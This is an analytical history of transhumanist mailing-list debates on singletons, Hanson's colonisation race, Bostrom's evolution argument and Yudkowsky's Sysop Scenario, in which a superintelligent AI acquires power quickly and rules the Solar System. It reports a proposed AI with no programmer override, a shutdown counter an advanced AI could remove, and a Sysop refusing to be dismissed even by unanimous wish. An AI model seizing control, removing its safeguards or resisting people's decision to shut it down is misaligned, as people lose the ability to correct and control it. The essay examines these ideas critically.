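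That comparison works less well for uploads. Short people share little except their height and would struggle to organise a revolt, whereas a million copies of one mind might trust one another completely. Hanson's argument is also about what governments would do with their power over uploads, so it does not show that a world authority would be worse than none. His next major paper on the future described a problem that such an authority might solve.

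### The race for the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked how colonists would behave after spreading through space for a very long time. They travel in "seeds" to "oases", such as stars, where they gather resources and launch more seeds. He assumed that the first seed to reach an empty oasis keeps it, because property claims are hard to enforce against ships travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that colonists' values differ or change, and that each colony chooses its own strategy.

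The central quantity is how many new colonies each colony founds:

New colonies per colony = seeds launched ÷ seeds needed for one to survive the trip.

In a hypothetical example, a colony has enough resources to build 1,000 seeds, and one in 100 survives, so it founds ten colonies. A rival with the same resources builds faster seeds that each take five times as much to make. It can build only 200, and one in 200 survives, so it founds a single colony, but that colony gets there first. As long as colonists at the front can found more than one colony each, some can give up part of that growth for more speed and move ahead of the others. This stops only when the fastest colonists found just one colony each, because they then have no growth left to give up.

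At the front, therefore, enormous growth at each oasis offsets enormous losses between oases. Colonists who fall behind are descended from the fastest ones, and if they keep their ancestors' values, they will hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He wanted to explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and starlight and no aliens, but the model also describes what humanity's descendants might do.

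Hanson announced the paper on the Extropians list on 17 March 1998. Ten days later he answered Wei Dai, who had asked whether competition between large regions would affect only their borders and leave the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said a model was needed to settle the question. The paper lists coordination among colonies as a subject for future research.

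The number of generations also matters. *Space races* describes a later model in which settlers travel very long distances in one step, so there are few generations and selection has less time to change their behaviour. Colonists who care about happy lives could also race as hard as anyone while stars remain unclaimed, then spend their resources on happiness. Hanson's bleak result therefore requires that the race change what colonists want or use up most of what they would have enjoyed.

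Hanson (2003) told the list that nobody could take over evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe". Bostrom agreed that this would require unified control, but thought such control might be both achievable and desirable.

### What counts as a singleton

On 8 September 1998, Bostrom defined a "singleton" on the Extropians list as a power that faces no external competition, so that only physics and its own standards limit what it does. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent one would form in the "non-distant future". Yudkowsky had taken this to mean an end to competition, and Bostrom corrected him, saying that a singleton could choose to allow ferocious competition among its members.

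In November, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition of a singleton. He wrote that it did not need a single mind and could pursue any of many goals, including letting humans and posthumans live as they pleased without coercion, but it had to avoid waste on a global scale. He gave Hanson's colonisation race as an example of what could not happen under a singleton.

The finished definition came seven years later. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level and named two of its powers:

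- It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
- It can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A government of the whole Earth would fail this test if independent space colonies were within reach. The definition leaves the form of rule open, and very different arrangements could have both powers:

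| Form | How it might prevent threats | How it might control its domain |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic world republic | No region has an army of its own | Elected representatives set taxes and boundaries |
| World dictatorship | Surveillance exposes rebels early | The ruler decides |
| Superintelligent AI | Its technology stays ahead of everyone else's | It enforces its rules directly, perhaps almost unnoticed |
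| Self-enforcing moral code | Followers act together against those who break it | The code tells followers how to divide resources |

Yudkowsky's Sysop would be a singleton of the AI kind. A moral code is the least obvious kind of singleton, because no one is in charge. Bostrom imagines a code that requires its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Suppose following it costs a person $30 a year, and each 1% of the population that follows it brings her $1 a year in better treatment. She loses money by joining while fewer than 30% follow the code and gains money once more than 30% do, so from that point the code should spread to everyone. The mechanism resembles the boycotts that Max More relied on, and like them it fails against someone who needs nothing from the others.

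By 2005 the thesis had become a "hypothesis" that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thought this more likely true than not. One of his main reasons was a historical trend from hunting bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. The other was that a group with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could stop everyone else from catching up. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether anyone could gain such a lead.

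The trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 191 in 2005, largely because empires broke up. States also grew partly to compete with their neighbours, and a world government would have no neighbours. The definition is also so broad that either a world dictatorship or a universally accepted moral code would confirm the forecast, which makes the forecast less informative.

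### Bostrom's argument from evolution

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued against the belief that evolution can be trusted to produce better forms of life. He described two ways it might fail to do so. In one, uploads buy specialised mental modules for arithmetic, language and even personal decisions, until efficient clusters of modules have replaced minds and nobody is conscious. In the other, workers remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks. He called agents "eudaemonic" if they stay conscious and do things such as joking, dancing and making friends for their own sake.

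His argument runs as follows:

1. Uploads and AIs can reproduce so quickly that their numbers outgrow the economy, and competition then becomes severe.
2. Under severe competition, eudaemonic agents may be less efficient than agents who have given up consciousness or leisure.
3. No one can reliably keep such efficient agents from arising. Encryption can prevent copying errors, but learning, growth and new combinations of modules can still change what an agent wants. Some people alive today would probably give up leisure in order to multiply.
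4. The remaining option is to change which agents do well, for example by taxing mental outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds.
5. A local power that does this becomes less productive than its rivals and eventually loses to them, or abandons the policy because it expects to lose.
6. Only a power without external rivals, a singleton, can therefore keep the policy in place.

Bostrom says that nobody has strong reason either to believe or to reject the second step, so his conclusion is conditional on it.

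Jokes and music might survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts this because much animal display serves sexual selection, and uploads may reproduce without sex. Auditors might also be able to inspect a mind's abilities directly, with fewer resources than display requires. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their wealth.

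A libertarian could ask why people who value leisure should need a government to pay for it when they could own property and live on the income. Suppose leisured agents as a group start with half of the world's wealth and tireless agents with the other half, and that the leisured agents' wealth grows at 2% a year and the tireless agents' at 4%. After 100 years the leisured agents own about an eighth of the total. After 500 years they own 0.006%, but they are about 20,000 times richer than when they started.

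Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the tireless agents would be using resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. He also thinks the leisured agents might lose what they have, since the tireless ones could rob them or get laws passed against them, and the leisured agents' own values might change. If everyone wants eudaemonic life to continue but each person leaves others to pay for it, the market will supply too little of it. Someone who cares only about the welfare of existing owners will find the loss of unclaimed resources less disturbing than Bostrom does. The risk of robbery is harder to dismiss, since protection firms face the same problem when one party can win every fight.

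The fifth step is the most doubtful. A less productive power loses only if its rivals can turn their productivity into conquest or take resources it needs. If defence is much easier than attack, or if settlers claim everything within a few generations, a moderately inefficient society could last as long as any other. The third step also counts against Bostrom's own remedy. If no one can predict how minds will change as they learn, the values of the singleton's rulers may change too, and no rival will be there to stop those rulers.

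Bostrom considered what would happen if nobody planned a singleton and the agents fought. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance by letting others inspect and alter their motives. Some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side while their support was still valuable, and so be permanently safe. But such an alliance would itself be a singleton, and Bostrom thought people could create one with less loss by avoiding the war.

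### The danger of permanent bad rule

Bostrom thought a singleton could be bad. If one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and the rest can see how their neighbours live. People under a bad singleton would have none of these protections. He added that a singleton might be inefficient, that creating one by force could start a war, and that surveillance and mind control might make it permanently stable. A good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within it, but their independence would last only as long as the singleton allowed it.

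He had already described dangers of both central rule and competition in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about threats that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. These included a misguided world government that stops technological progress, a repressive global regime, and a takeover by an upload that has made itself superintelligent. The paper also listed the gradual loss of human values through evolution, and sketched the argument that he expanded two years later. He preferred to deal with such threats through international agreement, but thought that a powerful state or coalition might sometimes have to act first and override another country's sovereignty.

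A singleton with a 20% chance of turning permanently bad would be a better choice than competition with a 30% chance of destroying what people value, if the two outcomes were equally bad. Nobody has evidence for either figure. The risk from a singleton also depends on who creates it and how, so an argument for singletons in general gives little support to any particular candidate. In his revised principles, More warns about concentrations of coercive power, which would count against nearly every candidate.

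### Three hard cases

Suppose every country signs a treaty against dangerous replicators and releases guard machines to enforce it. If the guards stop anyone from disabling them, they can protect the treaty's supremacy, but the treaty gives no control over taxes or territory. Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton can do very little as long as it has the power to do more. If the signatories can vote to give the guards new orders, they may form a singleton that has so far chosen to govern lightly. If nobody can change the orders, as under nanarchy, no agency has that wider power, and the countries remain free to compete in every way the treaty doesn't cover.

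A market protocol that everyone uses is less like a single ruling agency. Its users can usually move to another version, as some Ethereum users did in 2016, and the protocol itself pursues no goal, although its fees might resemble taxes and leaving it might be expensive. In the colonisation race, rival colonists could all use the same payment system and still spend their money on faster ships. The protocol would begin to resemble Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code only if its users refused to trade with anyone who joined the race, and if the racers needed that trade.

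In the last case, two superintelligences control 60% and 40% of the world's resources. Each one's chance of winning a war equals its share, and a war would destroy 30% of all resources. If they fight, the stronger can expect 42% of the original total and the weaker 28%. Both do better by adopting a common goal that weights their old goals 60 to 40. They become a singleton when neither can back out, which requires each to verify that the other has really changed and has not hidden an unaltered copy. Until then, they are two powers with a treaty. They can be a singleton even if they remain two minds. Everyone else might get no say in the common goal, and after the merger could no longer play one AI off against the other.

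## The Sysop Scenario, 2000 to 2001

A superintelligent AI could be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, and Eliezer Yudkowsky described what life under one might be like. He expected a benevolent superintelligence to run the Solar System much as an operating system runs a computer, doing whatever the inhabitants asked unless this would harm someone else. He named it the Sysop, after the system operators who manage shared computers, and called his forecast the Sysop Scenario. As under nanarchy, there would be no human officials to bribe or vote out, but the enforcer would be a mind that could reconsider its own rules.

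### A peace treaty among uploads

Yudkowsky was using the name by March 2000, when he reopened an argument with D. den Otter on the Extropians list. Den Otter expected advanced technology to kill almost everyone eventually, and wanted a group of people to upload simultaneously and become superintelligent together. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied on 12 March that the group should build a "Sysop Mind" instead. It would let den Otter upload and improve himself, but it would stay more intelligent than he was and probably let him act on the outside world only through a "Sysop API". An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests a program can make of the system it runs on.

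The next day Yudkowsky presented the Sysop as a peace treaty. He imagined a thousand people who upload, expand their minds and fight over the Solar System. If attack beat defence, they would fight until one of them owned everything. He thought the winner would gain little, because nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much matter. They should therefore all prefer an equal division, but none of them could trust another upload to enforce it. He also doubted that they could improve themselves at the same pace. He expected that the first upload to get far enough ahead would immediately write a Sysop, for fear that somebody else would do it first.

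Yudkowsky put each upload's chance of winning the war at 0.1% and the chance of a working Sysop at 30%. The 0.1% follows if exactly one of the thousand uploads wins and all have equal chances. He admitted on 15 March that the 30% came "out of thin air", though he later defended a range of 10% to 70%.

On 18 March he restated the choice in terms of matter. The Sysop offered a 10% to 70% chance of 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with, and uploading offered at most a 0.1% chance of 10⁵⁶. Someone who compared only the expected number of particles might choose uploading, which gives up to 10⁵³, over a million times the Sysop's maximum of 7 × 10⁴⁶. The Sysop is attractive only to someone for whom each addition of matter brings less extra happiness than the last.

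At this stage Yudkowsky did not promise that the AI would be safe. He agreed with den Otter that its motives were a "coinflip", because a sufficiently advanced mind might discover an objective morality and act on that instead of its programmers' suggestions. He would have welcomed such a discovery. He had also decided against giving the programmers an override, because he thought the public anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of not having one.

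Fifteen months later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) presented a near-book-length design for an AI whose goals would stay benevolent as it improved itself. Section 5.9 contains the fullest account of the Sysop. According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, a recollection from more than twenty years later, Yudkowsky also presented the idea to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001.

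### The Transition Guide

*Creating Friendly AI* distinguishes the Sysop from the Transition Guide, the AI that might create it. A Transition Guide is a Friendly AI of more than human intelligence that could affect the world in ways no group of humans could. It would have to decide whether to acquire this power, whether to use it, and how. Yudkowsky thought it should acquire the power as fast as possible.

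Yudkowsky expected intelligence to turn into material power quickly. A mind that could work out how proteins fold could design molecular machines, order the DNA for them from a commercial laboratory, and have another laboratory turn the DNA into protein. It would have nanotechnology as soon as the laboratories delivered. This forecast has done poorly so far. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could, and researchers now design new proteins with similar software, but nobody has used these tools to build a molecular assembler. A superintelligence might still find a quick route, though it would need to solve more than protein folding.

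If the AI rose to superintelligence quickly and chose the Sysop Scenario, Yudkowsky expected roughly this sequence:

1. The Transition Guide develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route.
2. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with nanomachines, or with still smaller devices if physics allows them.
4. The Sysop offers everyone alive a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on Earth. People could also stay for a while to think about it.

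Yudkowsky dismissed the common worry that only the rich would benefit, arguing that a superintelligence with nanotechnology would have no use for their money. An equal share of the Solar System for each of the roughly six billion people then alive would be about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, or roughly a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Nearly all of it would be in the Sun. A share of everything except the Sun would have the mass of a ball of rock about 65 kilometres across.

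People who stayed might keep the Earth as a refuge. Yudkowsky thought this fair if the share of humanity that stayed was at least the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. That share is about three millionths, so about 18,000 people would be enough.

The Sysop would cover the planet with its machines before asking people where and in what form they wanted to live, and everyone would live under it whatever they chose. Yudkowsky expected it to keep a presence on Earth, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", to stop people from attacking their neighbours or creating an AI on a home computer to torment it.

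### Living with an operating system

An upload would own matter and could do anything with it that did not harm others. In Yudkowsky's example, a resident who dislikes interference never notices the Sysop until he tries to turn his matter into a laser aimed at someone's house. His interface to the physical world then returns an "illegal operation" error instead of making the laser. Yudkowsky called this picture "incredibly anthropomorphic" and meant it only to show that an all-powerful system need not meddle.

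Like Miller and Drexler's capability security, the Sysop would prevent wrongs instead of punishing them. But it would check what each command would do, so a program that had gained access by trickery still could not use that access to cause harm. Because nobody could act on physical matter without going through the Sysop, it could also protect bodies and buildings, which Szabo's contracts could not.

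To do this, the Sysop has to be impossible to break out of. Yudkowsky compared it to Java, a programming language that can confine a program to a "sandbox", a closed area from which it cannot reach the rest of the computer. People break out of such sandboxes because human programmers make mistakes. He thought a superintelligence that knew all the laws of physics could build one that even a more powerful mind could not escape, since the problem was finite. But a finite problem may still be too hard for any mind to solve, and he did not prove that this one was solvable. In September 2000 he also concluded that the system had to be superintelligent, because anything human programmers designed would be easy to break.

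The laser is also an easy case. A harder case is a resident who wants to run an experiment with a one in a million chance of destroying her neighbour's house. If the Sysop forbids every act with any chance of causing harm, it will forbid nearly everything. If it allows small risks, it has to set a limit, because a million such experiments would probably destroy a house. Courts settle such questions with rules about negligence and insurance, but Yudkowsky left them to the AI's judgement.

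Residents might still live in very different communities, each with its own rules running on top of the Sysop's. Yudkowsky called these sets of rules "Sysop skins". The communities would resemble those that people could join under More's principles, except that the Sysop would step in if the rules let one member abuse another. Yudkowsky doubted that the future would look like this, mainly because it did not seem strange enough.

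### Copying and property

If the Sysop divided the Solar System equally again each time someone was born, a person could make six billion copies of himself. He and the copies would then own half of it, and everyone else's share would fall by half. Yudkowsky imagined humanity cloning itself into poverty within three subjective seconds, and credited Drexler with raising the problem in *Engines of Creation*.

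He suggested dividing the matter once, among the people alive at the Singularity, and keeping track of ownership after that. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give it at least one "Minimum Living Space". This might be enough computing power for the newcomer to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe, or until mining probes returned from another star. If parents keep at least one minimum for themselves:

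Largest number of people one share can support = size of the share ÷ Minimum Living Space.

If the minimum is a millionth of a share, someone with a whole share can make at most 999,999 copies. The copies would each have the minimum and could not copy themselves until they acquired more. Other people would keep everything they owned.

This rule deals with the misery in Hanson's economy of uploads, where a copy could go broke and lose its computer. But a family could still copy itself until each member had only the minimum, so most of the population might eventually live at that level, descended from the people most eager to reproduce. A larger minimum would mean fewer but richer people. The rule divides only the Solar System, so it leaves open who would own matter from other stars. Yudkowsky offered the scheme only as proof that the problem was solvable, and thought computing power might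 be so plentiful that nobody would need the scheme.

### Flipping through the deck

Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting one system came partly from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are uploads who live in small computers called polises, each with trillions of inhabitants or more. The polises are at peace, and Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explained why, since one aggressor is enough to start a war.

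He imagined that each new superintelligence founded a polis, so that everyone could pick a definition of Friendliness and live under it. Most of the superintelligences would be good, and a few would be evil but keep to themselves. As more appeared, one would eventually be an evil aggressor, and it would consume everyone not already protected by another superintelligence.

He gave no figures, but if each new AI has the same chance *p* of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among *n* AIs is:

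1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance that a new AI is an aggressor | After 100 AIs | After 500 AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

The formula assumes that each AI turns out good or bad independently. If they all shared one design with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance of at least one aggressor would be 1% regardless of the number of AIs, but the flaw would make all of them aggressors. The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, although later designers might learn from earlier ones.

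Attack must also beat defence, at least against people who have no superintelligence to protect them. If the good AIs could shelter everyone, the aggressor would have no victims. The good AIs could also agree to inspect each new AI before anyone switched it on. If they could enforce this everywhere, they would together be a singleton.

With a single Sysop, only one AI can go wrong, but its failure would affect everyone. Suppose 100 AIs each look after 1% of the population, and each has a 1% chance of being evil. If none can attack the others, on average 1% of people end up under an evil AI. The average is the same for a single Sysop with a 1% chance of being evil, but there is then a 1% chance that everyone ends up under an evil AI. The case for a single Sysop therefore depends on how easily an evil AI could spread by attacking the others, or on one AI being safer because its makers can concentrate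 on getting it right.

### A polis nobody can enter

If defence always won, no aggressor could conquer its neighbours, but someone could found a polis, create trillions of conscious beings inside it and torture them, and nobody outside could get in to help. Yudkowsky thought this even worse than war. Together with the card-deck argument, it meant that independent polises would lead to disaster whether attack or defence had the advantage. A Sysop could step in, because nobody would have defences strong enough to keep it out.

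An extropian might have accepted unequal or even harsh communities as long as members could leave. That principle does not excuse the torturer, because his victims never agreed to join him and cannot leave. A libertarian who thinks everyone has rights therefore has a reason to want somebody who can enter and stop him. Rejecting such intervention puts the torturer's privacy above his victims' freedom.

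Under this proposal, no computer can be fully private, because the Sysop must look inside a program to know whether it contains a suffering person or only a character in a game. It also needs a reliable test for consciousness. A faulty test could miss some victims, who would then get no help, or mistake imaginary characters for people, so that the Sysop would interrupt games and perhaps dreams. In December 2001, Yudkowsky answered the worry about privacy by writing that an AI with no interest in people's sex lives threatens their privacy no more than a distant star does, and will also stop anyone else from intruding.

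### A prediction, not a decision

*Creating Friendly AI* presents the Sysop Scenario as a subgoal, a means to a more basic aim, and Yudkowsky did not want programmers to build it into an AI. A Friendly AI would become a Sysop only if it expected this to be the best way to help people. Yudkowsky listed claims that, if true, would lead it to support several independent civilisations instead. One was that no single entity can be trusted with power. Another was that some people would hate living under a Sysop so much that their frustration outweighed the suffering it prevented.

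In March 2001, a list member worried that a Sysop might go wrong over an eternity. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would give up the role if the arrangement stopped serving its purpose.

In an SL4 post that he forwarded to the Extropians list in December 2001, Yudkowsky called the scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", and said that the first Friendly superintelligence would decide whether anyone needed a Sysop. He discussed it only so that people could say they knew of no unsolvable problem between them and the Singularity. He also mentioned Gordon Worley's alternative, the "Unix Scenario", in which no conscious mind would enforce the rules. Yudkowsky thought people would find this version less frightening, because they instinctively expect a powerful mind to behave like a tribal chief, but he considered it less plausible.

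This position is coherent, but it makes the proposal hard to argue with. The AI would presumably notice any good objection itself, so a critic can only argue that the AI might not be Friendly or might judge badly. The programmers would still have a large influence, because the basic values they gave the AI would determine which outcomes it preferred. Even if the AI decided not to rule, it would be making that decision for everyone.

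Since so much depends on the AI's judgement, its makers need a chance to correct it before it becomes too powerful. Yudkowsky proposed an "improvements counter" to give them one. If a self-improving program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, it should stop and call its programmers once it has made 50,000 that they have not approved. At 51,000 it should shut down. He called this a makeshift safeguard, since an advanced AI could remove the counter unless it understood and accepted the reason for having one. Once the AI could predict everything its programmers would say, it would learn nothing new from their instructions. He wanted the AI to follow, from then on, the corrections they would have made for good reasons.

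### Power without corruption

The extropians distrusted government because rulers abuse power, and Yudkowsky agreed with them about human rulers. He thought evolution had made people corruptible. Ancestors who used power to benefit themselves presumably left more descendants, who inherited the tendency. An AI would not have evolved this way, so he considered it no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women. He would not have trusted himself with such power either. In September 2000 he wrote that control over matter was too much power for any person or group, and that even benevolent people were "just not that smart".

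*Creating Friendly AI* advises seeking power only if corruptibility is specific to human minds. If minds in general were corruptible, the Transition Guide should not race to become as powerful as possible, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be able to reach that conclusion itself.

The evolutionary argument removes one motive for abusing power, but an AI might have others, because matter and security are useful for almost any goal. When another list member raised the Sysop's need for resources, Yudkowsky answered that it made no sense to consume humans in order to make humans happy. That is true of an AI that wants people to be happy. An AI mistakenly given the goal of producing as many smiling faces as possible might replace people with pictures without any error in its reasoning. It would still be pursuing its original goal, so it would not have become corrupt.

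### Why AI had to come before nanotechnology

The Sysop also had to arrive before a war fought with nanotechnology. In March 1999, in a passage that den Otter quoted, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He expected such a war before 2015, but his most realistic date for a self-improving AI that reached superintelligence was 2020. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) therefore proposed finishing the AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Earlier transhumanists had looked for ways to defend the world against gray goo, but he wanted to bypass the problem with superintelligence. Eugene Leitl (2000) quoted his words on this in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* before attacking the idea.

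In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that AI should be developed before nanotechnology, even if it was not the safer technology, because success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. A Sysop would end the danger from nanotechnology altogether, and even AIs of roughly human ability could work on defences against replicators and refuse to build weapons.

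His argument is easier to follow with numbers. Let *a* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and *b* the chance that nanotechnology does. If AI comes first and succeeds, a Sysop removes the other risk, so:

Total risk with AI first = *a*

Total risk with nanotechnology first = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *a*

With *a* at 40% and *b* at 30%, the total risk is 40% if AI comes first and 58% if nanotechnology does. Developing AI first is therefore safer, even though AI is the more dangerous of the two.

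This holds only if *a* is the same in both cases. If hurrying to finish before nanotechnology raises the risk from AI to 60%, building AI first becomes slightly worse than the alternative. Yudkowsky expected delay to bring little benefit. He argued in the paper's chapter on policy that faster computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly. Mature nanotechnology would speed this up by supplying extremely powerful computers. But his deadline came from the forecast of an early nanotechnological war, and no such war had happened by the end of 2015.

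## Objections to the Sysop and the move to coherent extrapolated volition, 2000 to 2004

Yudkowsky's argument that AI should be built first assumed that only a superintelligence could keep the peace. In September 2000 Alex Future Bokov disputed this on the Extropians list, arguing that people linked by computer networks could guard the world themselves. He called such a network an EarthWeb. Over the next fifteen months other critics asked whether anyone should trust a Sysop, what would happen if it failed, and whether people could refuse it or leave. Yudkowsky stopped promoting the Sysop scenario, and in 2004 he proposed that an AI should first work out what humanity would want it to do.

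### A planet linked by markets

The name came from *Earthweb*, a novel by Marc Stiegler, a software developer who had worked with Mark Miller on Xanadu. In the novel, robotic warships attack the Earth one after another, and people around the world use betting markets to advise the soldiers who board them. Bokov described something looser, a mixture of online discussion, shopping, auctions and email "on steroids" that would evolve into an entity in its own right.

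He and Yudkowsky had been arguing on a smaller list called transadmin, and on 17 September Yudkowsky forwarded part of the exchange to the extropians list. Yudkowsky agreed that an EarthWeb could outdo any individual, because it could combine thousands of flashes of genius, while one person might have only a few in a lifetime. But each flash would still have to fit inside a single human mind, so he considered the EarthWeb more than human but not superintelligent.

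Yudkowsky thought a guardian had to come up with a plan, invent the technology for it, and make sure people used the technology as planned. He expected an EarthWeb to be good at planning and bad at enforcement, because it would be public and spread across the world. He suspected it would plan to build an AI.

Bokov restated his case on 19 September. He accepted that an AI could do everything an EarthWeb could, but he thought an EarthWeb would be easier to build, "by definition friendly to human goals", and possibly good enough to prevent a technological disaster. He did not see why enforcement would be harder with an EarthWeb. If engineers built a "MatterOS", an operating system for nanomachines, it would carry out its operator's instructions whether they came from an AI or from a human consensus expressed through markets and reputations.

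Bokov was right that guard machines can enforce anyone's orders. In his reply two hours later, Yudkowsky mostly argued that humans should not be giving the orders. He wrote that the EarthWeb was "only as friendly as it is smart" and could make stupid mistakes, especially on emotional questions it had never considered. He expected its first version to consist of six billion people shouting their prejudices. He also thought that a superintelligence could take over any MatterOS that was not itself superintelligent.

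This last argument is the hardest for Bokov to answer, because an EarthWeb would have to stop everyone on Earth from building something stronger. His claim that an EarthWeb would be friendly by definition is also doubtful. A network that does what most of its members want may be hostile to a minority they dislike, and a betting market gives rich members more influence than poor ones.

Stiegler's markets might reduce prejudice by taking money from people who bet badly. If prejudiced bettors start with $90 million and well-informed bettors with $10 million, and the prejudiced lose a tenth of their remaining money to the informed on each question, the informed have most of the money after six questions. Yudkowsky objected that this takes several rounds of similar questions with clear answers, and nobody could hold several rounds on whether the first superintelligence would be Friendly. He suggested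 that an EarthWeb could divide such a question into smaller ones, with separate bets on each. That would help with questions engineers can test in advance, but would leave the rest to the judgement of whoever has the money.

### Trusting the people who build it

Samantha Atkins, a software developer, thought Yudkowsky was holding humans to a stricter standard than his AI. On 23 September she pointed out that an EarthWeb could include programs as well as people. She also argued that programmers know only what they put into an AI at the start, and cannot be confident about what will develop from it. She asked what gave a small team the right to keep its research secret when others could use it, and why the team thought it could find every mistake without outside help.

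Yudkowsky answered later that day that he had turned away from open source because half-finished AI might disrupt the economy, and because he was no longer sure that an AI industry would help him. He added that few people had shown they understood his design. By "solid", he had meant that superintelligence would be stable once it existed, perhaps for millions of years, not that it would be easy to build.

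Stability is a good reason to want a Friendly superintelligence, but it makes an unfriendly one worse, which strengthens Samantha Atkins's argument for letting outsiders check the design. In December 2001 Brian Atkins, who had founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky the year before to build Friendly AI, gave a better reason to trust the team. In a passage quoted by Jeff Bone, he wrote that the alternative was to wait until another organisation released a riskier AI, deliberately or by accident. If he was right, a careful team would be better than no team, but he gave no reason for it to work in secret.

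### "Sysop vs. Liberty"

The next long argument grew out of a discussion of simulations. On 13 March 2001, Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, asked the Extropians list to consider how people should behave if they might be living in a simulation. By 15 March, someone had asked how anyone could know or control what other people did with their "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Yudkowsky answered that people would control their own computronium, but only through the Sysop.

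In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Worley (2001) objected that the Sysop would tell him what he couldn't do with his own computronium, made by his own nanomachines. He blamed most of history's problems on people who controlled resources that did not belong to them. He thought anarchy would work well among superintelligences because they would not be too stupid or slow for it. He described a choice between living free at the risk of destruction and living safely in a cage, and he preferred freedom. But he admitted that either was better than the present, which he called "a cage with sharp spikes sticking inwards".

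Worley assumed that intelligence would make anarchy peaceful, but two superintelligences with incompatible goals might fight more effectively. His choice would also expose his neighbours to a risk of destruction that he can accept for himself but they may not want to share.

Yudkowsky replied with what he called his "Standing Challenge". As Robert Bradbury quoted it that afternoon, he asked critics to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would not let them do. He excluded full personal control of nanomachines as too intangible.

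This leaves out the libertarian's main complaint, which is about who has the final say. The philosopher Philip Pettit had argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Yudkowsky's best reply, in a post he forwarded that December, was that a nonhuman mind with no wish to order people around is as safe as a physical law. If so, the Sysop is more like gravity than a master. But people can test gravity repeatedly, and nobody had a comparable way to confirm a superintelligence's motives.

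### Consent that someone else can write

Bradbury took up the challenge by proposing to make a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours and remember having agreed to this. Yudkowsky replied, "Probably child abuse, but I'm not sure." He said the proposal looked "blazingly evil" to him, but allowed that some version might be acceptable.

Bradbury's example is in poor taste, but it exposes a real difficulty with the Sysop, which was supposed to let people do anything to one another with consent. A person who designs a mind can design it to consent. The Sysop would therefore have to make a moral judgement about which agreements were genuine. Human courts already make similar judgements about children and people under pressure, but no court has had to judge the consent of someone whose maker chose all her wishes.

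Another member, Justin Corwin, wanted to run a game theory experiment on simulated minds of roughly human intelligence. Most would be hurt, and he would delete them all afterward. Yudkowsky answered that Corwin could not simulate them in enough detail to create actual people and would have to study the question more abstractly. The Sysop would therefore forbid some concrete things. Yudkowsky's challenge holds only because he can deny that anyone *should* be able to do them, and the Sysop's view of what people should be able to do would decide the matter.

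The previous September, Samantha Atkins had asked how the Sysop would define individual rights and whether it would override her decisions "for your own good". She expected some people to rebel and asked how the Sysop would be friendly to them. Yudkowsky wanted a friendly AI that preserved individual rights, so it was not supposed to stop people from making foolish decisions about themselves. That is a fair reply about people's private lives, but it does not address the objections of someone who opposes the system itself.

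### Whether anyone could leave

Corwin also asked why he couldn't run away. Yudkowsky asked where he would get the matter for his starship, since all matter in the Solar System would be "SysopMatter". Anything the travellers built with their tools at Alpha Centauri would be SysopMatter too. Only unmodified biological bodies might safely be free of it. He thought nobody would notice this until they tried to hurt somebody.

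Jim Fehlinger asked more systematically whether one person could leave the Sysop for good by splitting off a universe of their own, whether two friends could leave together, and whether all the Sysop's clients could unanimously decide to abandon it. Yudkowsky replied by offering a Sysop-free lifeboat only if the arrangement broke down so badly that everyone would otherwise die. He added that torture and child abuse might then return to the universe.

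The Sysop's residents would therefore lack the right to leave, which More's 1998 principles relied on. Yudkowsky's argument about a torturer in a closed polis justifies stopping a torturer from leaving, and perhaps inspecting everyone else who leaves. The argument is less convincing in Fehlinger's last case, where every living person wants to dismiss the Sysop, because the Sysop could then justify staying only on behalf of people who do not yet exist.

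### When the only guard fails

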